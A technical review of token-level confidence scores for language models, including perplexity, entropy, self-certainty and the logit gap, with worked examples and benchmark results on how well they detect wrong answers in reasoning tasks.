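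Most textbooks define perplexity as the exponential of the mean negative log-likelihood, which averages −log of the probability of each token the model generated. In the second formula, Wang and colleagues instead use the probability of the most probable token and leave out the exponential.

Neither difference affects their results. They generate answers by greedy decoding, so the generated token is always the most probable one, and the formula equals the mean negative log-likelihood. The exponential is an increasing function, so applying it doesn't change AUROC or FPR95. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* also calls the average without the exponential "perplexity".

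With sampling, the negative log-likelihood and −log m_t can differ, because the model may not draw the most probable token. If it draws a token with a probability of 0.30 when the most probable one had 0.60, the negative log-likelihood of the drawn token is 1.20, which describes the text the user received. −log m_t is 0.51 whichever token is drawn, because it depends only on the distribution.

### A worked example

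Suppose the vocabulary has three entries and a model generates a three-token answer by greedy decoding.

| Step | Next-token distribution | Largest probability | −log of the largest | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.394 |
| 2 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.898 |
| 3 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.112 |
| Mean | | 0.827 | 0.212 | 0.468 |

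The exponential of 0.212 is 1.24, which is the perplexity in the standard sense. Its inverse, 0.81, is the geometric mean of the three token probabilities.

All three scores single out the second token as the doubtful one. If its distribution had been (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), the scores would all have improved, to 0.893, 0.116 and 0.373. They usually agree in this way because entropy depends heavily on the largest probability. The entropy of a distribution with largest probability m splits into two parts:

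H = [−m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m)] + (1 − m) × H_rest

The bracketed term depends only on m, and it falls as m rises above one half. H_rest is the entropy of the remaining tokens' probabilities after they are rescaled to sum to one. Its weight is 1 − m, so when m is close to one, H_rest has little effect unless the remaining probability is spread over very many tokens.

Entropy diverges from the other two scores when m is moderate. Changing the second distribution to (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) leaves maximum probability and perplexity unchanged, but the answer's mean entropy falls from 0.468 to 0.409 because the model now has one serious alternative instead of two. The effect can be much larger in a real vocabulary. If the top token has a probability of 0.60, the entropy is 0.67 nats when one rival has the other 0.40 and 3.44 nats when a thousand equally likely rivals share it. Entropy can therefore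 be higher when a model has many ways to begin a sentence than when it has two possible digits to choose from, even though only the choice of digit affects the result.

Maximum probability and perplexity always rank single tokens the same way, but they can rank answers differently once they are averaged over tokens. Suppose one answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.50, and another has two tokens at 0.74. The first answer has a slightly higher mean probability, 0.745 against 0.740. But the second is more confident by perplexity, with a mean negative log-likelihood of 0.30 against 0.35, because the logarithm gives more weight to the first answer's one weak token. Such reversals seem to matter little in practice, since the average AUROCs of the three scores in Wang and colleagues' mathematics tests are only about 0.01 apart.

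### Sums, minimums and selected tokens

Adding the token log probabilities instead of averaging them gives the log probability of the whole text, which is −0.636 in the worked example. If the model adds a fourth token with a probability of 0.98, the sum worsens to −0.657, but the mean negative log-likelihood improves from 0.212 to 0.164. Every extra token therefore worsens the sum, but it improves the average if it is more predictable than the rest.

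The minimum token probability scores an answer by its least probable token, which gives 0.60 in the example. It suits answers that a single wrong step can ruin. But a rare word or unusual phrase can also lower the score, and a longer answer is more likely to contain one.

Papers often list several of these scores as separate baselines even though some are bound to perform identically. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026), which studies whether entropy can track the quality of a model's output in use, defines nine: the average, maximum and sum of the token entropies; the average, maximum and sum of the negative log-likelihoods; perplexity; the geometric mean of the token probabilities; and the minimum token probability. Perplexity and the geometric mean are monotonic functions of the average negative log-likelihood, and the minimum probability is a monotonic function of the maximum negative log-likelihood.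 If all nine scores are oriented so that higher means more confident, they therefore give only six distinct rankings.

Other variants score only the parts of a chain of thought that seem most likely to decide the answer, because most of its tokens belong to explanations and connecting phrases. *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) takes the highest entropy among the tokens of computed numbers. In the duck-egg problem from GSM8K, those numbers would include the 9 remaining eggs and the final answer, 18, but not the $2 price, which is given in the question.

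*The First Token Knows* (2026) goes further and scores a single token, the first one with any content in the answer. It skips spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", takes the 100 most probable tokens at that position, and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. If H is the entropy of the rescaled distribution, the confidence is

φ = 1 − H / log 100

This score equals 0 when all 100 tokens are equally likely and 1 when one token has all the probability. The distribution (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) has a score of 0.805 if the other 97 candidates have negligible probability. The method works best when the first token distinguishes the possible answers. It may not distinguish numerical answers, since 18 and 144 both begin with the digit 1 and some models split numbers into separate digits.

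Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, compare scores averaged over three parts of a response: the reasoning, the summary that follows it, and the final answer within that summary. They also describe DeepConf, which can average over the end of a response or use the window of tokens with the lowest mean score. The lowest window is a compromise between the full average and the minimum. One odd word affects it less than it affects the minimum, and a long run of easy tokens elsewhere in the response doesn't raise it, as it would the full average.

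### Temperature scaling and energy

For temperature scaling, Wang and colleagues divide the logits by a constant τ = 0.7 and then average the largest probabilities as before. Because τ is below 1, each distribution becomes more peaked. The scaling happens after generation and doesn't change which token is most probable, so the answer stays the same.

The ranking of answers can still change. For example, suppose two answers have two tokens each, and there are only two candidate tokens at each position.

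| | Largest probabilities | Mean | After scaling with τ = 0.7 | Mean after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.99, 0.60 | 0.795 | 0.999, 0.641 | 0.820 |
| Answer B | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.790 | 0.869, 0.869 | 0.869 |

Scaling moves Answer B above Answer A, even though the individual tokens stay in the same order. The token at 0.99 can rise by at most 0.01, while both of Answer B's tokens gain 0.079.

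With more than two candidates, scaling can reverse even the ranking of two single tokens by probability. A top probability of 0.55 against one alternative at 0.45 rises to 0.57. A top probability of 0.50 against five alternatives at 0.10 each rises to 0.67, because each alternative is much less likely than the top token.

Energy, a score borrowed from work on detecting unfamiliar images, skips the softmax and uses the logits directly:

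Energy = (1/n) Σ_t −τ log Σ_j exp(z_t(j) / τ)

Here z_t(j) is the logit of entry j at step t. Energy becomes more negative as the logits grow, and low energy is meant to indicate a familiar input. Unlike the other baselines, energy depends on information that the softmax discards. With τ at 0.7, logits of 2, 1 and 0 have an energy of −2.18, while logits of 12, 11 and 10 have an energy of −12.18, even though both sets produce the same probabilities. When the model is nearly certain of a token, the energy is approximately minus that token's logit, so it measures the size of the top logit but barely reflects how far ahead of the others it is. Energy also can't be calculated if a provider returns only probabilities.

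### Self-certainty and the logit gap

The formula for entropy hides a choice that is easy to get wrong. Wang and colleagues write the score at each token as an expected value of −log p, without specifying which distribution supplies the weights. Shannon entropy requires the model's own probabilities as weights. Someone who instead codes a plain average over the vocabulary will calculate

−(1/V) Σ_j log p_t(j)

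where V is the number of entries in the vocabulary. For the three tokens in the worked example, this gives 2.03, 1.34 and 3.08. The second token has the highest entropy but the lowest plain average, because the plain average rises as the distribution becomes more peaked. Treating it as an uncertainty score would therefore tend to rank the most confident answers last. Wang and colleagues probably used the correct weights, since the AUROC of their entropy score stays close to that of maximum probability on almost every model and subject.

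With its sign left alone, the plain average is a usable confidence score. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, subtract log V from it and average over the answer:

Self-certainty = −(1/nV) Σ_t Σ_j log(V × p_t(j))

At each token, self-certainty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the model's distribution, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It has no upper limit and is 0 if every token is equally likely. The answer in the worked example has a self-certainty of 1.05.

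Entropy gives very improbable tokens almost no weight, while self-certainty gives every vocabulary entry the same weight. Changing the third distribution from (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to (0.98, 0.0199, 0.0001) lowers its entropy only slightly, from 0.112 to 0.099, but raises its self-certainty from 1.98 to 3.28. In a vocabulary of 100,000 entries, nearly all of the self-certainty score comes from tokens that the model would almost never generate.

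Kang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to use self-certainty. They prove that a small training step towards a desired token raises self-certainty at that position exactly when the token's probability is greater than the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. For the distribution (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), that sum is 0.46, so training towards the first token would increase self-certainty, but training towards the second would at first reduce it. The proof explains why training that makes desired tokens more likely also tends to make the model more certain. It doesn't show that the model will be more certain when it answers a new question correctly, which has to be tested separately.

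The logit gap compares the most probable token with one of its rivals. Zhou and colleagues number the tokens from 0 in order of decreasing probability and define

Δ_k = z_0 − z_k = log p_0 − log p_k

The gap between two tokens' log probabilities can be computed from their two logits alone, because the softmax denominator cancels. One study's main comparison uses Δ_19, the gap between the most probable token and the twentieth. Khanmohammadi and colleagues use the gap between the most probable token and the runner-up as one input to a trained classifier. In the worked example, the gaps to the runner-up are 2.89, 0.69 and 4.58.

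The logit gap between the top two candidates still distinguishes tokens whose probabilities are all close to 1. With only two candidates, raising the top probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds less than 0.001 to maximum probability but 2.3 to the gap. This extra resolution helps only if differences among near-certain tokens are related to correctness.

Self-certainty and the logit gap are more closely related than their definitions suggest. Zhou and colleagues calculate self-certainty from the K most probable tokens only, as the plain average of −log p over them. Substituting the definition of the gap gives

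Top-K self-certainty = −log p_0 + (1/K) Σ_k Δ_k

with k running from 0 to K − 1. When the model is nearly certain of a token, the first term is close to 0, and the score is simply the average gap to the K leading candidates.

### When only the top tokens are available

Many systems save or return the probabilities of only the most likely tokens, often the top 20. In theory, this can badly distort the scores. If 100,000 tokens were equally likely, the entropy would be 11.5 nats, the maximum for that many tokens. But the top 20 would contribute only 0.002 nats, so the truncated entropy would be close to zero, which normally indicates near certainty. *The First Token Knows* avoids this by rescaling the top probabilities, but rescaling also removes any record of how much probability lay outside the list.

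Real next-token distributions are rarely that flat. *Entropy Sentinel* recomputed its entropy statistics for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini on three mathematics benchmarks, using the full vocabulary instead of 20 probabilities per token. The AUROC of mean entropy changed by at most 0.002. Of the 11 statistics, only skewness and kurtosis, which describe the shape of the distribution of entropies within an answer, changed by 0.01 or more, and on the harder benchmarks they did slightly better with the truncated data. The check covers only one small model, but it suggests that 20 probabilities per token are enough for the standard entropy baseline.

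### The case for token-level baselines

These scores require no labelled answers and no second generated answer. A system that samples its tokens has already calculated the probabilities, and Kang and colleagues say their own score adds almost no computation.

Wang and colleagues report that computing the softmax over a large vocabulary can take nearly as long as generating the answer when answers are long. Greedy decoding needs only the largest logit, so the softmax can be an extra step. Much of the remaining overhead depends on the implementation. Saving every distribution for a 1,000-token answer with a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 400 megabytes at four bytes per number, but a program that updates a running average at each step needs to keep only one number for each score. Even by Wang and colleagues' estimate, the added time is comparable to generating one more answer, whereas methods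 that compare samples usually generate several.

The baselines are also easiest to interpret when the answer is a single token. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with only a letter and gives B a probability of 0.7, that is its probability of choosing B, just as an image classifier's largest softmax output is its probability for the class it predicts. The sum, average and minimum over one token are the same, so maximum probability and perplexity have identical AUROCs. If the model writes a chain of thought first, the probability of B is conditional on that reasoning, including any mistakes in it.

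## How the token-level baselines score on reasoning tasks

In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested maximum probability, perplexity and entropy as confidence scores on seven models and six benchmarks. The scores did poorly on mathematics, though better than chance, and only slightly better than chance on most other subjects. In later tests on other models and tasks, their results ranged from below chance to moderately useful.

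### The 2024 comparison

The comparison evaluated Chain-of-Embedding, a score computed from hidden states, against token-level baselines. Its six benchmarks cover four subjects.

| Subject | Benchmark | Content | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 1,318 |
| Mathematics | MATH | Competition problems | 5,000 |
| Reasoning | CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge, five choices | 1,221 |
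| Reasoning | TheoremQA | Problems that apply theorems from mathematics, science and finance | 800 |
| Knowledge | MMLU | 57 academic and professional subjects, four choices | see below |
| Reading comprehension | Belebele | Questions about a short passage, four choices | 900 |

Three of the models came from Meta (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B), three from Alibaba (Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-72B) and one from Mistral AI (Mistral-7B). The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Every model used greedy decoding and could generate up to 2,048 tokens. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer, even for multiple-choice questions, and each confidence score is an average over the whole response. A program marked the final answer by exact match.

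Nearly all responses finished within the limit. Llama3-8B on MATH had the highest share of unfinished responses, at 6.5%. An unfinished response usually has no final answer to match, so some of the responses marked wrong there may be incomplete rather than incorrect.

The next table gives AUROC and FPR95 averaged over the seven models. Where a subject has two benchmarks, both count equally.

| Subject | Maximum probability | Perplexity | Entropy |
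|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.650 / 81.4% | 0.653 / 80.5% | 0.661 / 79.8% |
| Reasoning | 0.546 / 93.2% | 0.550 / 92.9% | 0.552 / 92.9% |
| Knowledge | 0.545 / 93.0% | 0.548 / 92.8% | 0.549 / 91.9% |
| Reading comprehension | 0.583 / 90.4% | 0.587 / 90.7% | 0.590 / 89.1% |

Choosing among the three baselines makes little difference. Entropy has the highest AUROC in every subject, but its lead over maximum probability is never more than 0.011.

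At these values, filtering answers would help a user only a little. If half of a model's answers are right, a maximum-probability filter that keeps 95% of the right answers raises accuracy from 50% to 54% on mathematics and to 50.5% on reasoning.

In Wang and colleagues' results, the baselines did best on mathematics and worst on MMLU, where the final answer is a single letter after a short explanation. This doesn't fit well with their suggestion that long, varied output limits these scores, as on benchmarks such as MATH, where solutions can be very long. The subjects differ in many other ways, so length may still matter, but it can't be the main reason the baselines did better on some subjects than others.

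### Which models fall to chance

The averages conceal large differences between models. This table shows the AUROC of maximum probability for each one.

| Model | Mathematics | Reasoning | Knowledge | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.546 | 0.557 | 0.488 | 0.490 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.585 | 0.481 | 0.499 | 0.566 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.667 | 0.498 | 0.464 | 0.601 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.655 | 0.539 | 0.532 | 0.608 |
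| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.711 | 0.636 | 0.613 | 0.450 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.684 | 0.546 | 0.571 | 0.605 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.702 | 0.564 | 0.648 | 0.764 |

Seven of the 28 AUROC values are below 0.5, the level of chance, but none of those seven is on mathematics. Token probabilities therefore fall to chance on reasoning only for some models and tasks. For example, maximum probability had an AUROC of 0.481 and an FPR95 of 95.1% for Llama3-8B on the two reasoning benchmarks. Perplexity and entropy had about the same AUROC, at 0.484 and 0.486.

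To judge whether a value differs from chance, one needs its sampling error. If a score has no relation to correctness, the standard error of AUROC for m correct and n wrong answers is

SE = √((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

If Llama3-8B answered half the questions on each reasoning benchmark correctly, the standard error of its average AUROC is about 0.013, and any other split would make it larger. The observed average of 0.481 is therefore less than 1.5 standard errors below 0.5, which is too close to conclude that the score tends to rank wrong answers above correct ones.

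The knowledge results are less precise because the MMLU sample appears to have 570 questions, ten from each of the 57 subjects. The reported shares of finished responses include 99.82% and 99.65%, which match one and two unfinished responses out of 570. With two-thirds of the answers correct, the standard error is 0.026, so scores between about 0.45 and 0.55 are compatible with chance. Maximum probability scores in that range for four of the seven models (Mistral-7B and all three Llama models).

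The lowest value in the table is 0.450, for Qwen1.5-7B on reading comprehension. If a fifth of its 900 answers were wrong, that score is about two standard errors below chance, which isn't surprising for one result out of 28. The same model has the highest value on mathematics, at 0.711, so token probabilities that work for a model on one subject may not work on another.

The larger model had a higher AUROC for maximum probability in seven of eight comparisons between Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B or between Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-72B, but most of the gains were small. Llama3-70B has about nine times as many parameters as Llama3-8B, yet its AUROC was still near chance on both reasoning and knowledge.

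### What the Circe results add

The 2026 paper *Circe* reports the same baselines on the same six benchmarks for five models. Maximum probability has an average AUROC of 0.635 on mathematics, close to the 0.650 in the 2024 comparison. Much of this agreement comes from numbers that appear in both, so it is not fully independent confirmation of the earlier results.

Three of the five models, Qwen2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, also appear in the 2024 comparison. For these models, there are 108 results for maximum probability, perplexity and entropy across four subjects and three measures. All 108 match the figures from Wang and colleagues to two decimal places.

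Miao and colleagues write that they tuned on a random fifth of the questions and computed every reported result on the rest. Recalculating the results on a random four-fifths of the questions would almost never reproduce 108 numbers exactly, so these figures almost certainly come from the earlier paper. The Chain-of-Embedding results differ between the two papers, which suggests that Miao and colleagues recalculated those. Treating the two sets of baseline results as independent would count the same evidence twice.

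*Circe* provides a rough check on the older results in a separate experiment that tests each component of its method alone. One component is a transformed mean negative log-likelihood, which under greedy decoding must rank answers exactly as perplexity does. The table compares this component's average AUROC over the six benchmarks with the same average for the 2024 perplexity results.

| Model | Perplexity, 2024 comparison | Mean negative log-likelihood, *Circe* |
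|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.611 | 0.603 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.534 | 0.538 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.595 | 0.582 |

The differences are small enough that a different subset of questions or slightly different software could explain them. This agreement supports the older results overall, but not the results for individual subjects.

The new baseline evidence by subject comes from the other two models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives AUROC and FPR95.

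| Model and score | Mathematics | Reasoning | Knowledge | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, maximum probability | 0.633 / 82.3% | 0.638 / 83.0% | 0.605 / 90.8% | 0.600 / 87.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, entropy | 0.654 / 80.9% | 0.638 / 79.5% | 0.608 / 90.3% | 0.598 / 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, maximum probability | 0.620 / 79.3% | 0.602 / 85.1% | 0.672 / 85.9% | 0.650 / 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, entropy | 0.633 / 78.4% | 0.609 / 83.5% | 0.681 / 84.8% | 0.664 / 85.7% |

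All these results are above chance, including those on reasoning, where Llama3-8B was at chance. On the reasoning benchmarks, maximum probability works better for Qwen2-1.5B than for Qwen2-7B, which is from the same family and has more than four times as many parameters. This is evidence against small model size being the problem. Even so, a threshold set for 95% recall accepts at least 78% of the wrong answers.

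Miao and colleagues plotted the AUROC of perplexity against accuracy for all 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy ranged from 6.9% for Mistral-7B on MATH to 95.3% for Qwen2.5-14B on Belebele. The AUROC fell below 0.5, the level of chance, in several combinations, and these had low accuracy. An average over two benchmarks can therefore hide one result below chance and another well above it.

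The energy score, computed from the logits without a softmax, varies strangely between models. On mathematics it had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.56 for the three models with repeated figures, but 0.748 for Qwen2-1.5B and 0.720 for Qwen2.5-14B. For both new models it beat maximum probability, perplexity and entropy by a wide margin. Energy may work better for these two models, or the two teams may have calculated it differently. Running one implementation on all five models would show whether the calculation explains the difference.

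Miao and colleagues also tested Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images as well as text. Maximum probability, perplexity and entropy had AUROCs of 0.616, 0.619 and 0.617, with an FPR95 of 89% to 91%. These results are slightly worse than those for text-only mathematics.

### Errors in formal programs

A model can also solve a reasoning problem by translating it into a formal program and leaving the deduction to other software. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether token-level scores can detect errors in such programs. Five models wrote programs in SMT-LIB, a standard language for logical constraints, and the Z3 solver computed the answers. Only DeepSeek-V3 provided token probabilities.

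Translating the questions into programs introduced many errors. On ProntoQA, a set of logic questions, DeepSeek-V3 answered every question correctly in ordinary text but only 45% correctly through programs. On ProofWriter, where the premises are stated explicitly, accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. The paper gives the example "Everyone who studies math or physics and works hard will succeed," which could be translated to require hard work from both groups or only from the physics students. Both versions are valid code, so if the model writes the wrong one, the solver will still run it and draw conclusions that follow logically from it.

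Across four sets of questions, perplexity's AUROCs ranged from 0.561 to 0.618. Entropy's ranged from 0.517 to 0.587 on three of the sets and reached 0.700 on the fourth. Perplexity did better than entropy on those three sets but much worse on the fourth.

Ganguly and colleagues also measured how much the error rate would fall if the system used each score to withhold its most uncertain answers. With the best threshold for perplexity, the error rate fell from 33% to 25% on StrategyQA, which requires knowledge of the world as well as logic, but only from 55% to 54% on ProntoQA. These are best-case figures, because choosing the best threshold required knowing which answers were wrong.

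The AUROCs may also be best-case figures. None of the more than 200 in the paper's tables is below 0.5, even for crude measures such as the number of rules in the grammar of the generated programs, which one would expect to fall sometimes above chance and sometimes below. Ganguly and colleagues probably chose the direction of each score after seeing which answers were correct. If so, the entropy score's AUROC of 0.517 could have been 0.483 in its intended direction.

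### Many versions of one problem

*LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reports the most negative results. It uses templates to generate many versions of the same problems. In one template, a cook peels and sautés some food, and the task is to work out how long this takes. The cook's name, the food and the quantities vary, but the steps of the solution stay the same.

The templates come from GSM-Symbolic (based on GSM8K), FinChain (finance) and EngTrace (engineering). Mondorf and colleagues took 100 templates from each collection and generated 1,000 versions of each template, or 100,000 questions per collection. The prompt contained five worked examples, and the models answered by greedy decoding with a chain of thought. GSM-Symbolic answers had to match exactly, while answers in the other two collections could be off by about 1%.

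The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B. Mondorf and colleagues treat wrong answers as the positive class, which doesn't affect AUROC. They computed each score twice, first on the question and then on the model's answer. The question scores can't reflect a mistake in the answer, because they are fixed before the model generates anything. They can show at most that a question is unusual or hard.

| Text scored | Score | GSM-Symbolic | FinChain | EngTrace |
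|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Perplexity | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Question | Entropy | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Question | Self-certainty | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Answer | Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Answer | Entropy | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Answer | Self-certainty | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Scores on the answer were barely better than scores on the question, and perplexity was worse. In all three collections, wrong answers tended to have slightly lower perplexity than right ones. With 100,000 independent answers, an AUROC of 0.44 would be far outside sampling error. But each collection contains only 100 kinds of problem, and versions of one template are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

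The paper also gives odds ratios, which measure how the odds of a correct answer change when a score rises by one standard deviation. For the perplexity of the answer, the odds changed by at most 8%. On EngTrace, the same rise in the perplexity of the question was associated with a 69% fall in the odds, yet its AUROC was only 0.54. This can happen because a few extreme values can have a large effect on an odds ratio but little effect on AUROC.

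The wrong answers in this test could be detected. On GSM-Symbolic, counting how many tokens separate an answer from the nearest of a set of correct answers to the same template gave an AUROC of 0.78, so the correctness labels were not too noisy for any score to succeed. Comparing this method with perplexity would be unfair, though, because it needs a set of correct answers.

Mondorf and colleagues report similar trends for their other models, which have 3 to 72 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B is therefore less likely to be an unusually bad case, as Llama3-8B was in the 2024 comparison.

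### Results in the baselines' favour

Qwen2-72B had the best token-level results in the 2024 comparison. On reading comprehension, its AUROC was 0.764 for maximum probability and 0.776 for entropy, both fair on Hendrycks and Gimpel's scale. The FPR95 for entropy was 71.4%.

On mathematics, entropy for the same model had an AUROC of 0.704 and an FPR95 of 65.8%, much better than the FPR95 of about 81% that the equal-variance normal model predicts for that AUROC. About a third of the wrong answers had higher entropy than 95% of the right ones, so a system could reject them and lose only 5% of the correct answers. For a model that is right half the time, this would raise accuracy among the accepted answers to 59%.

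High AUROC values on easy benchmarks are less reliable because they depend on few wrong answers. Qwen2.5-14B answered 95.3% of the 900 Belebele questions correctly and got only about 42 wrong, so its AUROC of 0.650 for maximum probability has a margin of error of roughly ±0.09. Qwen2-72B was also right on nearly all of these questions, so its 0.764 is similarly uncertain. The mathematics results don't have this limitation, since MATH alone has 5,000 problems.

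*Softmax Probabilities (Mostly) Predict Large Language Model Correctness on Multiple-Choice Q&A*, a 2024 paper by Benjamin Plaut, Khanh Nguyen and Tu Trinh that Wang and colleagues cite, also supports the baselines. Its finding and the near-chance results on MMLU can both be true, because the 2024 comparison that produced those results averaged each score over a whole explanation, not just the letter of the chosen option. The poor results are evidence against that average, but not against the probability of the chosen letter.

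### When the baselines work

The table below shows the results. Each range covers whichever token-level scores the study tested among maximum probability, perplexity and entropy. All the models date from 2023 to early 2025. None is a reasoning model, so these results may not hold for models that generate much longer chains of thought.

| Performance | Task and model | AUROC | FPR95 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
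| Moderately useful | Reading comprehension, Qwen2-72B | 0.76–0.78 | 71–76% | Wang and colleagues |
| Moderately useful | Mathematics, Qwen1.5-7B and Qwen2-72B | 0.70–0.72 | 66–78% | Wang and colleagues |
| Weak | Mathematics, average of seven models | 0.65–0.66 | 80–81% | Wang and colleagues |
| Weak | All four subjects, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-14B | 0.60–0.68 | 78–92% | Miao and colleagues |
| Weak | Geometry with diagrams, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.62 | 89–91% | Miao and colleagues |
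| Mostly weak, varies by dataset | Formal programs, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.52–0.70 | not reported | Ganguly and colleagues |
| Barely above chance | Reasoning and knowledge, average of seven models | 0.54–0.55 | 92–93% | Wang and colleagues |
| At chance | Reasoning, Llama3-8B | 0.48–0.49 | 95–96% | Wang and colleagues |
| At chance | Knowledge, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B | 0.46–0.51 | 90–94% | Wang and colleagues |
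| At or below chance | Answers to templated problems, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.44–0.53 | not reported | Mondorf and colleagues |

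## Hard questions and wrong answers are different targets

In most of the tests described so far, a model answered each question once, so a score could reach a good AUROC just by being higher on easy questions. Cross-question discrimination is how well a score ranks questions by how often the model answers them correctly. Within-question discrimination is how well it ranks correct answers above wrong answers to the same question.

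Zhou and colleagues show with a small example how AUROC mixes detecting hard questions with detecting wrong answers. A model answers two questions ten times each, getting nine answers right on question 1 and one right on question 2. Every answer to question 1 gets a confidence score of 1, and every answer to question 2 gets 0. The ten correct and ten wrong answers form 100 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

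| Correct answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Result | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Question 2 | 81 | correct answer scores higher | 81 |
| Question 1 | Question 1 | 9 | tie | 4.5 |
| Question 2 | Question 2 | 9 | tie | 4.5 |
| Question 2 | Question 1 | 1 | wrong answer scores higher | 0 |

The pooled AUROC, which counts all the pairs together, is 0.9. Within each question it is 0.5, so the score is no better than chance at picking the right answer out of the ten.

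A perfectly calibrated score can still fail to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. If every answer to an easy question is scored 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but right and wrong answers to the same question get the same score.

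### Measuring the two abilities separately

Let S_qi be the score of answer i to question q. For a question with both correct and wrong answers, pick one of each at random and call them i⁺ and i⁻. Zhou and colleagues define

Within-question AUROC = P(S_qi⁺ > S_qi⁻) + ½ P(S_qi⁺ = S_qi⁻)

and average it over questions, giving each the same weight. They leave out questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, because these offer no pair to compare.

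For the other ability, let S̄_q be the mean score of all answers to question q, and r_q the share of them that are correct. The concordance index, or C-index, is

C-index = P(S̄_q > S̄_q′ | r_q > r_q′) + ½ P(S̄_q = S̄_q′ | r_q > r_q′)

The C-index is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher accuracy also has the higher mean score. Random scores would give 0.5 on both measures. In the two-question example, the C-index is 1.

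Pooled AUROC is a weighted average over the two kinds of pair. If A_same is the share of same-question pairs ranked correctly, A_diff is the same share for different-question pairs, and N_same and N_diff are the numbers of pairs, then

AUROC = (N_same × A_same + N_diff × A_diff) / (N_same + N_diff)

Same-question pairs make up 18 of the 100 in the example, but their share shrinks quickly as questions are added, falling to one in 30 with 30 equally hard questions. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 99.05% of pairs on average came from different questions, so even a complete failure within questions would barely affect the pooled figure.

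### Results for five reasoning models

Zhou and colleagues tested five reasoning models: Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and Google's Gemma 4-E4B and Gemma 4-26B. The questions were 30 problems each from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, two years of an American school mathematics competition, and 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions from GPQA-Diamond. Each model answered every question 512 times, for a total of 660,480 responses. Most of the analysis uses the 641,173 responses that had a usable final answer.

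They compared four scores, each averaged over the whole answer: the logit gap between the most probable token and the twentieth, self-certainty over the top 20 tokens, negative entropy, and maximum log probability. Wang and colleagues call the last score, with its sign reversed, perplexity. The table gives each score's within-question AUROC followed by its C-index, both averaged over the three benchmarks.

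| Model | Logit gap | Self-certainty | Negative entropy | Maximum log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 / 0.764 | 0.672 / 0.752 | 0.499 / 0.647 | 0.493 / 0.640 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 / 0.758 | 0.644 / 0.750 | 0.502 / 0.643 | 0.501 / 0.642 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.656 / 0.776 | 0.655 / 0.775 | 0.666 / 0.774 | 0.667 / 0.775 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.568 / 0.732 | 0.573 / 0.728 | 0.482 / 0.623 | 0.471 / 0.610 |
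| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 / 0.668 | 0.529 / 0.662 | 0.510 / 0.632 | 0.508 / 0.628 |
| Average | 0.615 / 0.740 | 0.615 / 0.733 | 0.532 / 0.664 | 0.528 / 0.659 |

The C-index is higher in all 60 combinations of model, score and benchmark, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero in only 34.

GPT-OSS-20B is near chance within questions on all four scores. Negative entropy and maximum log probability are near or below chance for every model except Gemma 4-E4B. The choice of score matters more than it did in the 2024 comparison. For Qwen3-8B, the logit gap beats maximum log probability by 0.18 within questions.

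The two measures aren't strictly comparable, because the C-index averages hundreds of scores per question, which removes much of the noise. So Zhou and colleagues also compared single answers. With the logit gap, a correct answer scored higher than a wrong answer to the same question in 58.3% of pairs, and higher than a wrong answer to a different question in 80.1%. For maximum log probability, the figures were 50.7% and 69.9%. The pooled AUROCs were 0.799 for the logit gap and 0.697 for maximum log probability, almost the same as the different-question figures. Someone who saw only the 0.799 would think the logit gap was fairly good at spotting wrong answers.

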